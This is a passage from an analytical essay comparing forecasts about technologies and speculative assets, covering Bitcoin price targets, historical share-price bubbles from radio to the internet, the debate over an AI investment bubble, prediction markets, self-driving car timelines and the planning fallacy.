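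It is reasonable to suspect that financial interests influence Bitcoin forecasts. Saylor's company held more than $59 billion of Bitcoin in December 2025, so a 1% rise in the price would have added about $590 million to the value of its holdings. Lee became chairman of a company that bought more than $12 billion of ether, another cryptocurrency. Many of the panellists Finder names run crypto businesses, which do better when the public is excited about Bitcoin. These forecasters also face few consequences for being wrong. Hayes, who called his past predictions "pretty shit" according to DL News, said of his $200,000 forecast, "If I'm wrong, it doesn't matter."

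The forecasters who owned Bitcoin may still have been sincere. People who expect Bitcoin to rise are more likely to buy it and to start companies around it, so belief could lead to ownership rather than the reverse. Saylor has also risked far more on his forecast than most sceptics have on theirs. A better test would be to compare forecasters' predictions before and after they buy or sell, or to compare owners' predictions with those of people who know the market equally well but own no Bitcoin.

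The Finder panel's advice was more cautious than its forecasts. Its average forecast implied a gain of about 50% in a year, yet only 43% of the panellists recommended buying Bitcoin, while 38% recommended holding it and 19% selling it. Some may have thought the risk too great, and others may have forecast a high price without being confident enough to recommend buying.

### Telling bias from noise

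Forecasters who are usually wrong in the same direction are biased, not just noisy, since noise alone would make them equally likely to be too high or too low. The forecasts for 2022, 2025 and 2026 were far too high, and more of those for 2024 were too high than too low. This suggests a bias towards optimism, but the forecasts for 2022 and 2025 come from press reviews that chose striking examples.

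A single event, such as a scare about encryption, affects all 21 forecasts in the Finder panel, so they don't count as 21 separate tests. The number of years matters more than the number of forecasters. Finder surveys its panel every quarter, so a researcher could compare each January's median forecast with the price that December. If the medians were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the years were independent, at least nine out of ten medians would be too high only about 1% of the time.

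The test should use medians because a correct forecast of the average price can be too high in most years. Suppose Bitcoin costs $100,000 and has a 60% chance of falling to $60,000 over the next year and a 40% chance of rising to $210,000. The average outcome is $120,000. If the same situation recurred each year, a forecast of $120,000 would be too high about six years out of ten, but it would be too low by a larger amount in the other four, so the errors would balance out. Bitcoin has often made gains this large, and forecasters rarely say whether their target is an average, a median or the outcome they think most likely.

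Forecasters may also have expected past growth to continue. Bitcoin's price rose by more than 15,000% over roughly a decade, according to Hostetler, which is about 65% a year. At that rate, it would have risen from $95,000 to about $157,000 during 2025, close to Saylor's target, and from $88,000 to about $145,000 during 2026, somewhat above the Finder average. Saylor and the panel may therefore have been extrapolating, which had worked well for many years. Lee's $250,000 forecast and Draper's repeated forecasts required much faster growth.

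## Share prices of new technologies, from radio to the internet

A company's share price can collapse even while its technology succeeds. In January 1926, a share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), then the leading American radio manufacturer and broadcaster, cost $43. The price peaked at $568 in September 1929 and was down to $15 in 1932. As Goldfarb and Kirsch point out in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), it did not recover until the 1960s, even allowing for dividends, and by then RCA made most of its money from television.

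Americans kept buying radios after RCA's share price collapsed. The US census found a set in about 40% of homes in 1930 and more than 80% by 1940. Someone who predicted in 1929 that most families would own a radio was right, but would have lost 97% of their money if they had bought RCA shares at the peak and sold them in 1932.

Not all of that loss came from expecting too much of radio. According to Bierman of Cornell University, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell from 381 in September 1929 to 199 in mid-November. It reached about 41 in July 1932. So $100 invested in the index at its peak shrank to about $11, while $100 invested in RCA shrank to less than $3.

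### What counts as a bubble

*The Bubble Triangle*, a history of financial bubbles, uses "bubble" for any steep rise in a price followed by a steep fall. Goldfarb and Kirsch call that a boom and bust, and keep "bubble" for cases in which foolish buying drove the price up. The two look the same on a price chart, because RCA's buyers in 1929 would have lost just as much if they had made a reasonable bet that went wrong. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore also look for an influx of novice investors and an identifiable story about how the technology will make money.

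Economists and historians often disagree about whether a particular boom was a bubble. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* (1991) notes that standard statistical tests detect no bubble in a hundred years of share prices, although historians treat 1928–29 as a classic example.

Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether there was a bubble in early telephone shares. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his invention, the National Bell company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Its rival Western Union then agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last of those shares sold for $600. Shares in its successor company doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884 while Bell's patents were in dispute, and recovered to above $200 after the Supreme Court upheld the patents. Much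 of this movement fits the news about competition and patents. The buyers in 1879 were also few and mostly rich; even the smaller holders owned shares worth three years of an average worker's pay.

### Why some technologies set off a bubble

Most earlier research on speculation looked only at cases where it occurred, which can't show what causes bubbles, because technologies without bubbles may have had the same features. Goldfarb and Kirsch, who teach entrepreneurship at the University of Maryland, instead started from major innovations that economists had listed to study long waves of economic growth. They chose 58, whether or not anyone had speculated on them, and read newspapers from the time to learn what people expected. Where no share index existed, they sometimes built one.

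The publisher's description gives a sample of 88 technologies over 150 years. Goldfarb and Kirsch derived their explanation from the original 58, then tested it unchanged on 30 newer technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery. The 30 are the better test, since anyone can design an explanation to fit cases they have already seen.

They found that some major technologies led to bubbles and others did not. In a separate project, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues estimated how often bubbles occur. They began with 16 innovations in *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014). Their later published study covered 51 and found bubbles after about 73% of them. The study included only major innovations from firms with traded shares, so this rate does not apply to new technologies in general.

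Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that make a bubble more likely, and radio in the 1920s had all of them.

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** Department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast to sell more sets. Nobody knew whether the money lay in broadcasting, in sets or in transmitters, so investors could find a reason to buy shares in any of them.
- **Firms devoted to the technology.** Investors could bet on radio by buying RCA. They can't easily bet on a technology that belongs to a small division of a large company.
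- **A good story.** A broadcast of the Metropolitan Opera in 1922 let the public hear what radio could do. Events like this can persuade many investors of the same thing at once. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, for example, preceded 127 share offerings by aviation firms.
- **Novice investors.** The rising market of the 1920s drew in people who had never owned shares or lived through a crash.

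The laser, by contrast, had no boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no comparable event that drew investors to it, and no plausible story about how entrepreneurs would make money from it. A technology's importance does not explain the difference. Insulin transformed the treatment of sick children, yet they found no speculation in it.

Their most informative comparison is of one technology in two cities. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Newspapers covered it widely, and nobody yet knew whether the profits would come from selling lamps or selling electricity. But local business leaders financed Brush's company, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in the companies that sold Brush's system and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered with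 £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

This comparison supports the claim about novices, though London differed in other ways too. The companies there had temporary local monopolies, which gave investors another reason to buy.

The theory's definition of a bubble is also a problem. Goldfarb and Kirsch count a boom and bust as a bubble only if it had novices and a story, so every bubble will have both by definition. A fairer test is whether the four factors predict booms and busts, which Goldfarb and Kirsch can identify from prices alone. University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) says the factors separated speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance". Goldfarb and Kirsch are more cautious in the book, where they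 say that a bubble may fail to form even when all four factors are present and discuss technologies for which the theory wrongly predicted one.

### The internet: use and share prices

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for two decades, wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet. To argue against the promise of online shopping, he said his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

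Toby Lenk, the head of the online toy shop eToys, believed that traditional retailers would soon be obsolete, and said his company was losing money "fast on purpose, to build our brand". At $86 a share, eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us.

| | Use of the internet | Shares in internet companies |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | About half of American adults are online; about 1% of retail sales happen there | The Nasdaq index, which has many technology companies, peaks at 5,132, up from 1,005 in August 1995 |
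| Enthusiast's forecast | Traditional shops will soon be a thing of the past | eToys will earn enough to justify a value above that of Toys "R" Us |
| Sceptic's forecast | Online shopping and news will not replace shops and newspapers | Prices are far too high and will fall |
| Outcome | About 90% of adults are online by 2019; about 16% of retail sales happen there by 2024 | The Nasdaq falls to 1,185 in September 2002; eToys closes in March 2001 |

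The figures for use come from the Pew Research Center and the US Census Bureau, and those for shares from Goldfarb and Kirsch.

Stoll was wrong about online shopping, but his comparison with the mall would have been a good reason to avoid eToys shares. In 1999, eToys had revenue of $30 million, about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. Toys "R" Us made a profit of $376 million that year. To justify valuing eToys 35% higher at the same multiple of profit, investors had to expect it to earn about $508 million a year. A person could believe that online shopping would grow enormously and still doubt that eToys, which was losing money, would earn more than the largest toy chain.

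Lenk's prediction about shops was premature, and he was wrong about his own company. Toys "R" Us went bankrupt in 2018, 17 years after eToys closed, and Goldfarb and Kirsch report that it was ruined by competition from Amazon and Walmart, not from specialist online toy shops. Most retail sales still take place in shops. In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb advises being very careful about buying shares in something because you use it. Customers of eToys could see that the site was useful, but they could infer little from this about whether it would make money.

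Recognising that internet shares were overpriced was not much use without knowing when they would fall. An index of 400 internet companies rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months, which still left it at twice its starting level. A sceptic who sold at the end of 1997 because prices looked absurd would have done better to hold on through the first nine months of the crash.

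Evidence also suggests that inexperienced people were buying. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as those of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, and recent entrants made 40% in 2000. This fits the claim that novices inflate bubbles, but rising prices also attract novices, so their arrival may have been partly a result of the boom.

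### A boom and bust without foolish investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that shares in a new technology can boom and crash even if every investor is rational. Their model has an "old economy", which uses existing technology, and a tiny "new economy", which tries out the new technology.

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it will make the economy more or less productive. Adopting it everywhere at once would be reckless, so people try it on a small scale and learn from the results.
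2. At this stage, uncertainty raises the price of shares in the new economy. Profits compound, so a good outcome adds more than a bad one takes away. A firm that grows by 10% a year for ten years becomes 2.6 times as large. If it is equally likely to grow by 0% or by 20%, its average size after ten years is 3.6 times the original.
3. Investors don't demand much extra return for this risk, because the new economy is too small to affect their total wealth. If the technology fails, they lose little.
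4. Good results raise expected profits, and share prices rise. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology.
5. Once that becomes likely, investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money around, because everything they own will depend on the technology. They demand a higher return, which means paying less for the same expected profits. Eventually this effect outweighs the good news, and prices fall.

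A share's price can fall even when a technology does better than expected, if investors also start to want a higher return. Investors who want 8% a year will pay about $93 for a share that will pay $200 in ten years. If the technology then does better than expected and the payment rises to $240, but investors now want 12% a year, they will pay only about $77.

In the model, the logarithm of the price includes a term for uncertainty. If nobody will ever adopt the technology widely, that term is ½*A*²*σ*², where *σ* measures the uncertainty about productivity and *A* increases with the time remaining. On adoption, the term becomes ½*A*²(1 − 2*γ*)*σ*², where *γ* is investors' aversion to risk. Pástor and Veronesi set *γ* at 4, so the multiplier on *A*²*σ*² changes from +0.5 to −3.5, and uncertainty now lowers the price by much more than it had raised it.

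In a model simulated 50,000 times, the economy adopted the new technology in about 2% of runs. In those runs, the average ratio of the new firms' market value to their capital rose and then fell by 2.9 over five years. No investor in the model expects the fall. It appears only because historians select the technologies that succeeded, and in those cases good news about productivity came first and the rise in risk came later. Across all technologies, including the forgotten ones, investors earn a fair return.

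The internet boom matched several of the model's predictions. A share's beta measures how far it tends to move when the wider market moves by 1%. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts if internet risk was spreading through the economy. American productivity growth also sped up after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in American railways, whose shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%.

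Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its creators' own code and found that the crash in share prices depends on an artificial assumption. The economy must decide on one preset date whether to adopt the technology or give it up for good. As that date approaches, a little good news can change the expected decision from rejection to adoption, so risk jumps. In the more realistic version, where people can adopt the technology at any time, risk rises gradually, and with the original settings share prices climb throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that this version gave very similar results, but they were looking at the ratio of market value to capital, which falls because the firms' capital grows quickly, even though shareholders keep gaining. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash in the realistic version only with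 settings they consider implausible.

The model also requires profits to keep improving while prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready found that actual and forecast profits at the most highly valued fifth of Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their share prices after 2000. Bad news about profits therefore explains the crash better than rising risk does.

This does not prove that investors were foolish. In an earlier paper, Pástor and Veronesi argued that high prices were reasonable while nobody knew how fast internet companies would grow. A crash caused by disappointing profits fits that argument well. But the argument is hard to test because, as Goldfarb and Kirsch observe, someone can always find a justification for a price after the fact. Justifying a price of $86 a share for eToys meant assuming a fair chance that it would become more profitable than any toy shop in America.

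### How often steep rises end in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama denies that bubbles exist in any useful sense, because nobody has found a reliable way to predict when a rise will end. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this by examining what followed each steep rise, rather than starting from known crashes. They searched American data from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

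| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Steep rises | 40 | 107 |
| Followed by a crash | 21 | 53 |
| Not followed by a crash | 19 | 54 |
| Average return over the next two years | 0% | 7% |
| The same, compared with the local market | 0% | 0% |

Fama was right about average returns. American industries that crashed returned −42% over two years and the others returned 46%, so the two groups' returns cancelled out. A sceptic who bet against all these industries and put the money in the wider market would have gained nothing, even before costs.

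The chance of a crash, however, rose with the size of the run-up. It was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, 53% for those that had beaten it by 100 and 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. Someone who always forecast a 53% chance after a 100-point run-up would get a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%. Forecasting 80% after a 150-point run-up would score 0.16 (lower is better), so extreme rises do help to predict crashes.

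Predicting the date is harder. During the dot-com boom, software shares first met the test in March 1999. They rose another 59% over the next eleven months, but by March 2001 they were 36% below their March 1999 price. Anyone who bet against them in March 1999 would have had to bear losses before making a profit. Software shares had also met the test in August 1978, and they rose 128% over the following two years.

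Greenwood and colleagues found other features that helped to identify which price rises would end in a crash. Prices in those industries tended to become more volatile and to accelerate, companies issued more new shares, and newer firms gained more than older ones. Heavy trading did not help, because it was common whether or not a crash followed. These patterns also helped to predict returns, which is evidence against Fama's view. But the episodes are not independent, since four of the 21 American crashes were parts of the internet crash. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

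### The dispute over AI shares

Warnings about AI shares were common by late 2025. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) reports that analysts at the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks thought valuations were climbing to levels not seen since the internet crash. Technology investors replied by distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one. Thornhill thought both were probably under way.

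Some investors in AI accept the word "bubble". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble*, reports that venture capitalists at a conference that December thought "bubbles are good for innovation". Bubbles can benefit society even when shareholders lose their money, as many did on Britain's railways, so this view doesn't answer a sceptic who thinks the shares are overpriced.

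Sceptics in 2026 mainly criticised AI spending. In The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky calls the AI build-out probably one of the five largest bubbles in capital spending. In June an author told Salon (2026) that a $700 billion bubble had grown to $1.4 trillion in a year and that spending was still accelerating.

As a rough calculation, if companies put $1.4 trillion into data centres and chips that last five years, and investors want 10% a year, the equipment must bring in about $370 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts ten years, the figure is about $230 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, before costs, though other companies earn money from AI too. Whether enthusiasts or sceptics are right therefore depends on whether revenue keeps multiplying for a few more years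 or slows before the equipment wears out, which for chips bought in 2026 would be in 2031 on the five-year assumption.

By the end of 2025, AI companies' profits had not yet fallen as profits did in the internet crash, so they gave the sceptics little support. Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of companies held by five large AI funds rose along with their share prices between October 2022 and December 2025. But share prices depend on future profits, and companies that sell chips and data centres can report excellent profits while their customers keep spending, even if those customers never earn the money back.

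The boldest enthusiasts expect AI to change the whole economy. In the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, Crashes* (2026), a panellist forecasts that AI, together with technologies such as robotics and energy storage, will raise real economic growth to a sustained 6% to 8% a year. At 7%, an economy doubles in about ten years. Growth that fast would appear in official statistics within a few years, so this forecast will be easier to check than most claims about what AI shares are worth.

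On the sceptical side, a podcast summary on StationLM suggests that the AI bubble may burst within two to three years, because investors want their money back and AI chips lose value quickly, but that the technology could still pay off over decades. The internet followed that pattern. "May burst" is too vague to score, but Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash would make it precise. A sceptic who made the prediction in December 2026 would be right if AI shares fell by at least 40% from some point before the end of 2028.

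## Whether forecasts of tools and of speculative assets fail differently

Nobody appears to have scored forecasts about software tools and forecasts about speculative assets by the same method. People surveyed about AI revenue for 2025 expected about half the actual figure, while well-known Bitcoin forecasters expected about twice the closing price. These separate records can't settle whether the two kinds of forecast fail differently, because journalists selected the Bitcoin forecasters largely for their prominence, whereas the AI forecasts came from a survey.

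### The nearest comparisons

Prediction markets come closest to a common method for tools and speculative assets because people bet on both on the same site. On Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 8 cents implies roughly an 8% chance. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts until the outcome was known.

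Buyers of long shots, which are bets priced below 10 cents, lost money in both crypto and technology. In crypto they lost 15% with markets weighted equally and 13% with dollars weighted equally. In technology they lost 21% and 19%, although the 19% is too uncertain to rule out a gain. So people seem to overpay for unlikely outcomes in both categories. This doesn't make them enthusiasts, because a long shot can also be a bet against something that is almost certain to happen.

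Language models are about equally accurate at forecasting crypto and forecasting science and technology. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on resolved Polymarket questions. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.164 to 0.176 for crypto and 0.159 to 0.190 for science and technology. However, the models saw only the question and couldn't look anything up, so unlike human forecasters, they had to forecast Bitcoin's price without knowing its current price.

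Two other comparisons are even less conclusive. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports that Polymarket's prices were slightly more accurate on science, technology and health than on the economy (0.103 against 0.125, where lower is better), while Kalshi's were less accurate (0.192 against 0.073). Each figure covers fewer than 40 markets. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.230 on AI questions in March 2023, against 0.151 on all questions. The AI score is barely better than they would have got by saying 50% every time, so questions about tools are not always easy.

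Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that Kalshi's crypto price contracts were close to perfectly calibrated during their last day, though less so more than a month ahead. The paper has no category for technology. Its crypto result is compatible with the poor record of year-end price targets, because traders can price a contract well without knowing which way the price will go. For example, about 50 cents is right for a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the day above its current price.

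Two forecasting contests give a better hint of a difference. In the M6 competition, which began in 2022, teams forecast how 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank over successive four-week periods. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 of 163 teams forecast more accurately than a benchmark that gave every rank an equal chance. Eleven teams beat the benchmarks for both forecasting and investing, and their forecasts were at most 2.2% more accurate than the benchmark's.

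The previous contest in the series, M5, covered goods people buy to use. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, according to *M5 accuracy competition* (2021). The best method was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, according to an attendee's notes in *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020). That gain is about ten times the largest among the eleven M6 teams, and M5's benchmark was probably stronger. But the contests used different measures of error, and forecasting Walmart's sales is very different from forecasting the spread of a new technology.

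### Why a price should be harder to forecast

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a difference. The cost and use of a technology often follow a trend for many years, and a forecaster can simply extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. They put themselves at points in the past, forecast later costs from earlier ones, and measured the errors. In their basic model,

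*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the yearly trend and *n* is a random shock. Trends sometimes broke, but mostly they lasted long enough to be useful. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013. This is evidence about costs rather than use, and it covers only technologies whose costs somebody kept recording. Many failures never get that far.

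The same equation can describe the price of a share or a token, but the shocks are usually much larger relative to the trend. Suppose a technology's cost and a token's price both have a trend of 0.1 a year, but a typical yearly shock is 0.1 for the cost and 0.6 for the price. After *t* years the trend adds up to 0.1*t*, while independent shocks typically add up to their yearly size times √*t*. The trend therefore exceeds the accumulated shocks after one year for the technology and after 36 years for the token.

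Prices have no large, dependable trend, mainly because traders act on the gains they expect. If everybody knew that a token would be worth 50% more in a year, people would buy it now, and the price would rise until most of the expected gain had gone. *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 2015, a reprint of a 1965 paper) turned this idea into a theorem, showing that under fairly general assumptions the next change in price is uncorrelated with earlier changes. Investors can still earn an average gain as a reward for waiting and taking risks.

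To predict a change in price, a forecaster has to find a mistake in what other buyers expect. Suppose a payment app has 10 million users, everyone expects it to have 20 million in a year, and investors value the firm at $10 for each expected user. The firm is already worth $200 million. A year later the app has 21 million users and the firm is worth $210 million. Someone who forecast 19 million users was nearly right about the growth, but at $10 per user should have expected the firm's value to fall to $190 million, when in fact it rose.

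Actual prices fit this argument fairly well over short periods. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, cites Eugene Fama's finding that the average correlation between one day's price change and the next was only 0.03 for 30 large American companies between 1957 and 1962. Even a real pattern may be worth little to traders. Baquero describes a study of 12 indices that might predict Bitcoin's price. Only two produced significant excess profits as trading signals, and only during large price swings.

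The case against forecasting an asset's price tomorrow is stronger than the case against ever judging it too expensive. Shiller points out that returns on shares, unlike the weather, are easier to forecast over years than over days. He also argues that the usual tests could easily miss a price that drifts far from any reasonable value and returns slowly.

### When belief moves the price

Forecasts can also change prices. In Shiller's account of a bubble, news of rising prices makes people enthusiastic, they pass on stories that seem to justify the rise, and new buyers push the price up further. Jain, summarising a 2003 article by Shiller, calls this "price-to-price feedback". An enthusiast's forecast may come true for a while because people believe it, even if nobody has found a new use for the asset. The process can reverse when the price falls.

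Belief affects what a tool does less than it affects the price of a speculative asset. The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to make them faster, but it made them slower. Belief does affect how many people try a tool, and enthusiastic investors can fund improvements to it. But those effects take time and depend on engineers getting something to work, whereas a buyer can raise the price of a token within seconds.

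### A common measure

To compare forecasts of quantities as different as revenue and Bitcoin's price, a scorer can measure each forecast against a naive one:

skill = 1 − |ln(forecast ÷ outcome)| ÷ |ln(naive forecast ÷ outcome)|

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the naive forecast scores 0. Worse forecasts have negative scores, with no lower limit. Because errors are measured in logarithms, forecasts of twice and half the outcome are equally wrong. Servan-Schreiber uses a skill score of the same form for probabilities, with Brier scores in place of logarithmic errors.

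In the payment-app example, a single error of two million users gives the forecaster a score of 0.87 for the number of users and −1.05 for the firm's value. The scores differ because the error is small relative to the growth from 10 million to 21 million users, but large relative to the 5% change in the firm's value.

The table applies the measure to the 2025 revenue survey and to a typical Bitcoin target for that year. In both rows the naive forecast is "no change", which for revenue means the $4.7 billion that respondents saw as the current figure.

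| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Forecast | No change | Outcome | Forecast's error | Naive error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.64 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| Price of Bitcoin | $200,000 | $95,000 | $88,000 | 0.82 | 0.08 | −9.7 |

These two examples illustrate the measure but don't support general conclusions about tools or assets. The forecasts were about equally bad, since one was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the other too high by a factor of 2.3. The scores are far apart mainly because revenue grew more than sixfold, while Bitcoin ended the year close to where it began. If Bitcoin had opened at $93,000 instead of $95,000, its score would have been about −14.

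The result is completely different for 2024, when Bitcoin rose from about $42,000 to $95,000. Matrixport's target of $125,000 scores 0.66, the same as the revenue forecast. Adding up the errors before dividing is a better way to combine forecasts than averaging their scores. For the Matrixport target and the $200,000 target, adding the errors first gives −0.23, while averaging the scores gives −4.5 because a single year when the price barely moved dominates the average.

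The choice of naive forecast matters just as much for revenue. Using Epoch AI's corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion lowers the respondents' skill to 0.59. A naive forecaster could also have extended a growth rate, as many respondents did. The respondents' skill would be 0.26 against a forecast that revenue would double and −0.40 against a forecast that it would triple. Most of the apparent skill therefore came from knowing that revenue was growing fast, which was already widely known.

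### Blockchain as software and as tokens

Blockchain is hard to classify because its promoters sold it both as a shared database for businesses and as tokens for investors. In a World Economic Forum survey published in 2015, 58% of the executives and experts expected blockchains to hold 10% of global GDP by 2025, which would have been more than $11 trillion. All crypto tokens together were worth a little over $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025, and Bitcoin made up more than half of that. Even if every token counts as business use, the forecast was nearly three times too high.

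In 2017 Gartner forecast that blockchain would add $176 billion of value to businesses by 2025. No official statistic measures this, so the forecast can't be scored. But some of the most prominent business projects failed. In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced they would close TradeLens, a blockchain for tracking shipping containers, because too little of the industry had joined. The same month, the Australian stock exchange abandoned its plan to run share settlement on a blockchain and wrote off about A$250 million.

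Stablecoins, by contrast, grew quickly. These tokens are designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the amount in circulation rose from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to about $300 billion by late 2025. Polymarket's customers paid for their bets in the stablecoin USDC, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count trades worth $24.6 billion between November 2022 and March 2026. Someone who dismissed blockchain as useless in 2020 missed this growth, as did a business that chose a shipping database as the example of where blockchain was going.

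This use is hard to separate from speculation, though. Bets in the crypto category made up two-thirds of the purchases on Polymarket and a quarter of the money. Many people also hold stablecoins between purchases of other tokens. After the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022 and crypto prices fell, the total amount of stablecoins in circulation had shrunk by about a third by the autumn of 2023.

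Stablecoins also show that an asset's price can be easier to forecast than its use. Apart from brief slips, a forecast that the largest ones would trade at one dollar has been almost exactly right. But a forecast made in early 2020 that the amount in circulation would stay the same would have been about 60 times too low by late 2025.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are clearly a tool, yet enthusiasts' forecasts about them were years too early. In August 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in use by ride-hailing services. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In October Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None of this happened on time, and Ford closed its self-driving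 venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

The forecasters were less wrong about whether the technology would work at all. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast that somebody would run one by 2021 was correct. But Lyft provided about 830 million rides in 2024, and a majority of those would be roughly 8 million a week. By February 2026, more than four years after Zimmer's deadline, Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about a twentieth of that number.

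Forecasters in 2016 had a trend to look at, since Google's test drivers in California had to take over about once every 1,250 miles in 2015 and once every 5,000 miles in 2016. But nobody knew how rare takeovers had to be before a company could safely remove the driver, or how long the last and rarest problems would take to solve, so even a perfect forecast of the trend would not have given a launch date.

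Once Waymo had paying passengers, forecasters could extrapolate from ridership, which was a better basis than they had before. The service reached 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, and the number quadrupled over the next year and a half. Enthusiasts had expected this growth to begin sooner, but a sceptic who judged the technology only by its missed deadlines would have underestimated the growth.

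### A better dividing line

Sorting the cases by whether a quantity had a steady past works better than sorting them by tool or asset.

| Quantity | Tool or asset | Its past | How forecasts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of solar modules | Tool | Steady fall | Extending the trend worked |
| AI companies' revenue | Tool | Fast growth over a few years | Right direction, but half the outcome |
| Time saved by AI coding tools | Tool | No comparable earlier measurements | Wrong direction |
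| Start of large robotaxi services | Tool | Nothing to extend | Years too early |
| Price of a large stablecoin | Asset | Steady at one dollar | "No change" worked |
| Price of Bitcoin | Asset | Steep, irregular growth | "No change" was hard to beat |

The tools appear at both ends of this list, from solar modules to robotaxis, and so do the assets. Predictability depends on how far a quantity usually strays from its own past path, and a quantity can be predictable without a trend, as the stablecoin row shows. Farmer and Lafond found no long-term trend in the price of coal, which had moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years after inflation, although power stations were burning coal throughout. Six cases can't establish a rule, particularly when some were chosen for being awkward, but they show that whether something is a tool or an asset is not a reliable guide to how predictable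 it is.

Forecasters can test in advance whether a trend is "steady" by checking whether extending it would have beaten a forecast of "no change" in earlier years. Extending Bitcoin's long-run growth of about 65% a year would have been more accurate than "no change" in 2023 and 2024, but less accurate in 2022, in 2025 and in 2026 up to early December. Over the five years together its skill is −0.14, which is worse than "no change", even though the growth rate has an unfair advantage because it comes from a period that includes most of those years. A price can therefore rise enormously over a decade without its trend helping to forecast the following year.

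Whether something is an asset still matters to a forecast, because it affects how long a pattern is likely to last. When investors notice a dependable rise in an asset's price, they buy until the rise is no longer dependable. Buyers can't end the fall in the cost of solar modules this way, because someone who expects modules to be 10% cheaper next year can wait but can't get next year's price today.

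## Why enthusiasts and sceptics both misjudge

Bitcoin's erratic price history explains why price targets miss by a lot, but not why most of them are too high. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores were mostly too low, even though the scores had been rising steadily. Psychologists, economists and some of the forecasters have suggested causes for these one-sided errors, but most of the causes fit only some of the scored cases.

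### Underestimating how long a project takes

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan, even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 students who were finishing their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own prediction. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 48.6 days. The real delay was longer still, because the 55.5-day average leaves out four students who hadn't submitted two semesters later.

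The students' predictions were off on average, but they did contain information. Students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

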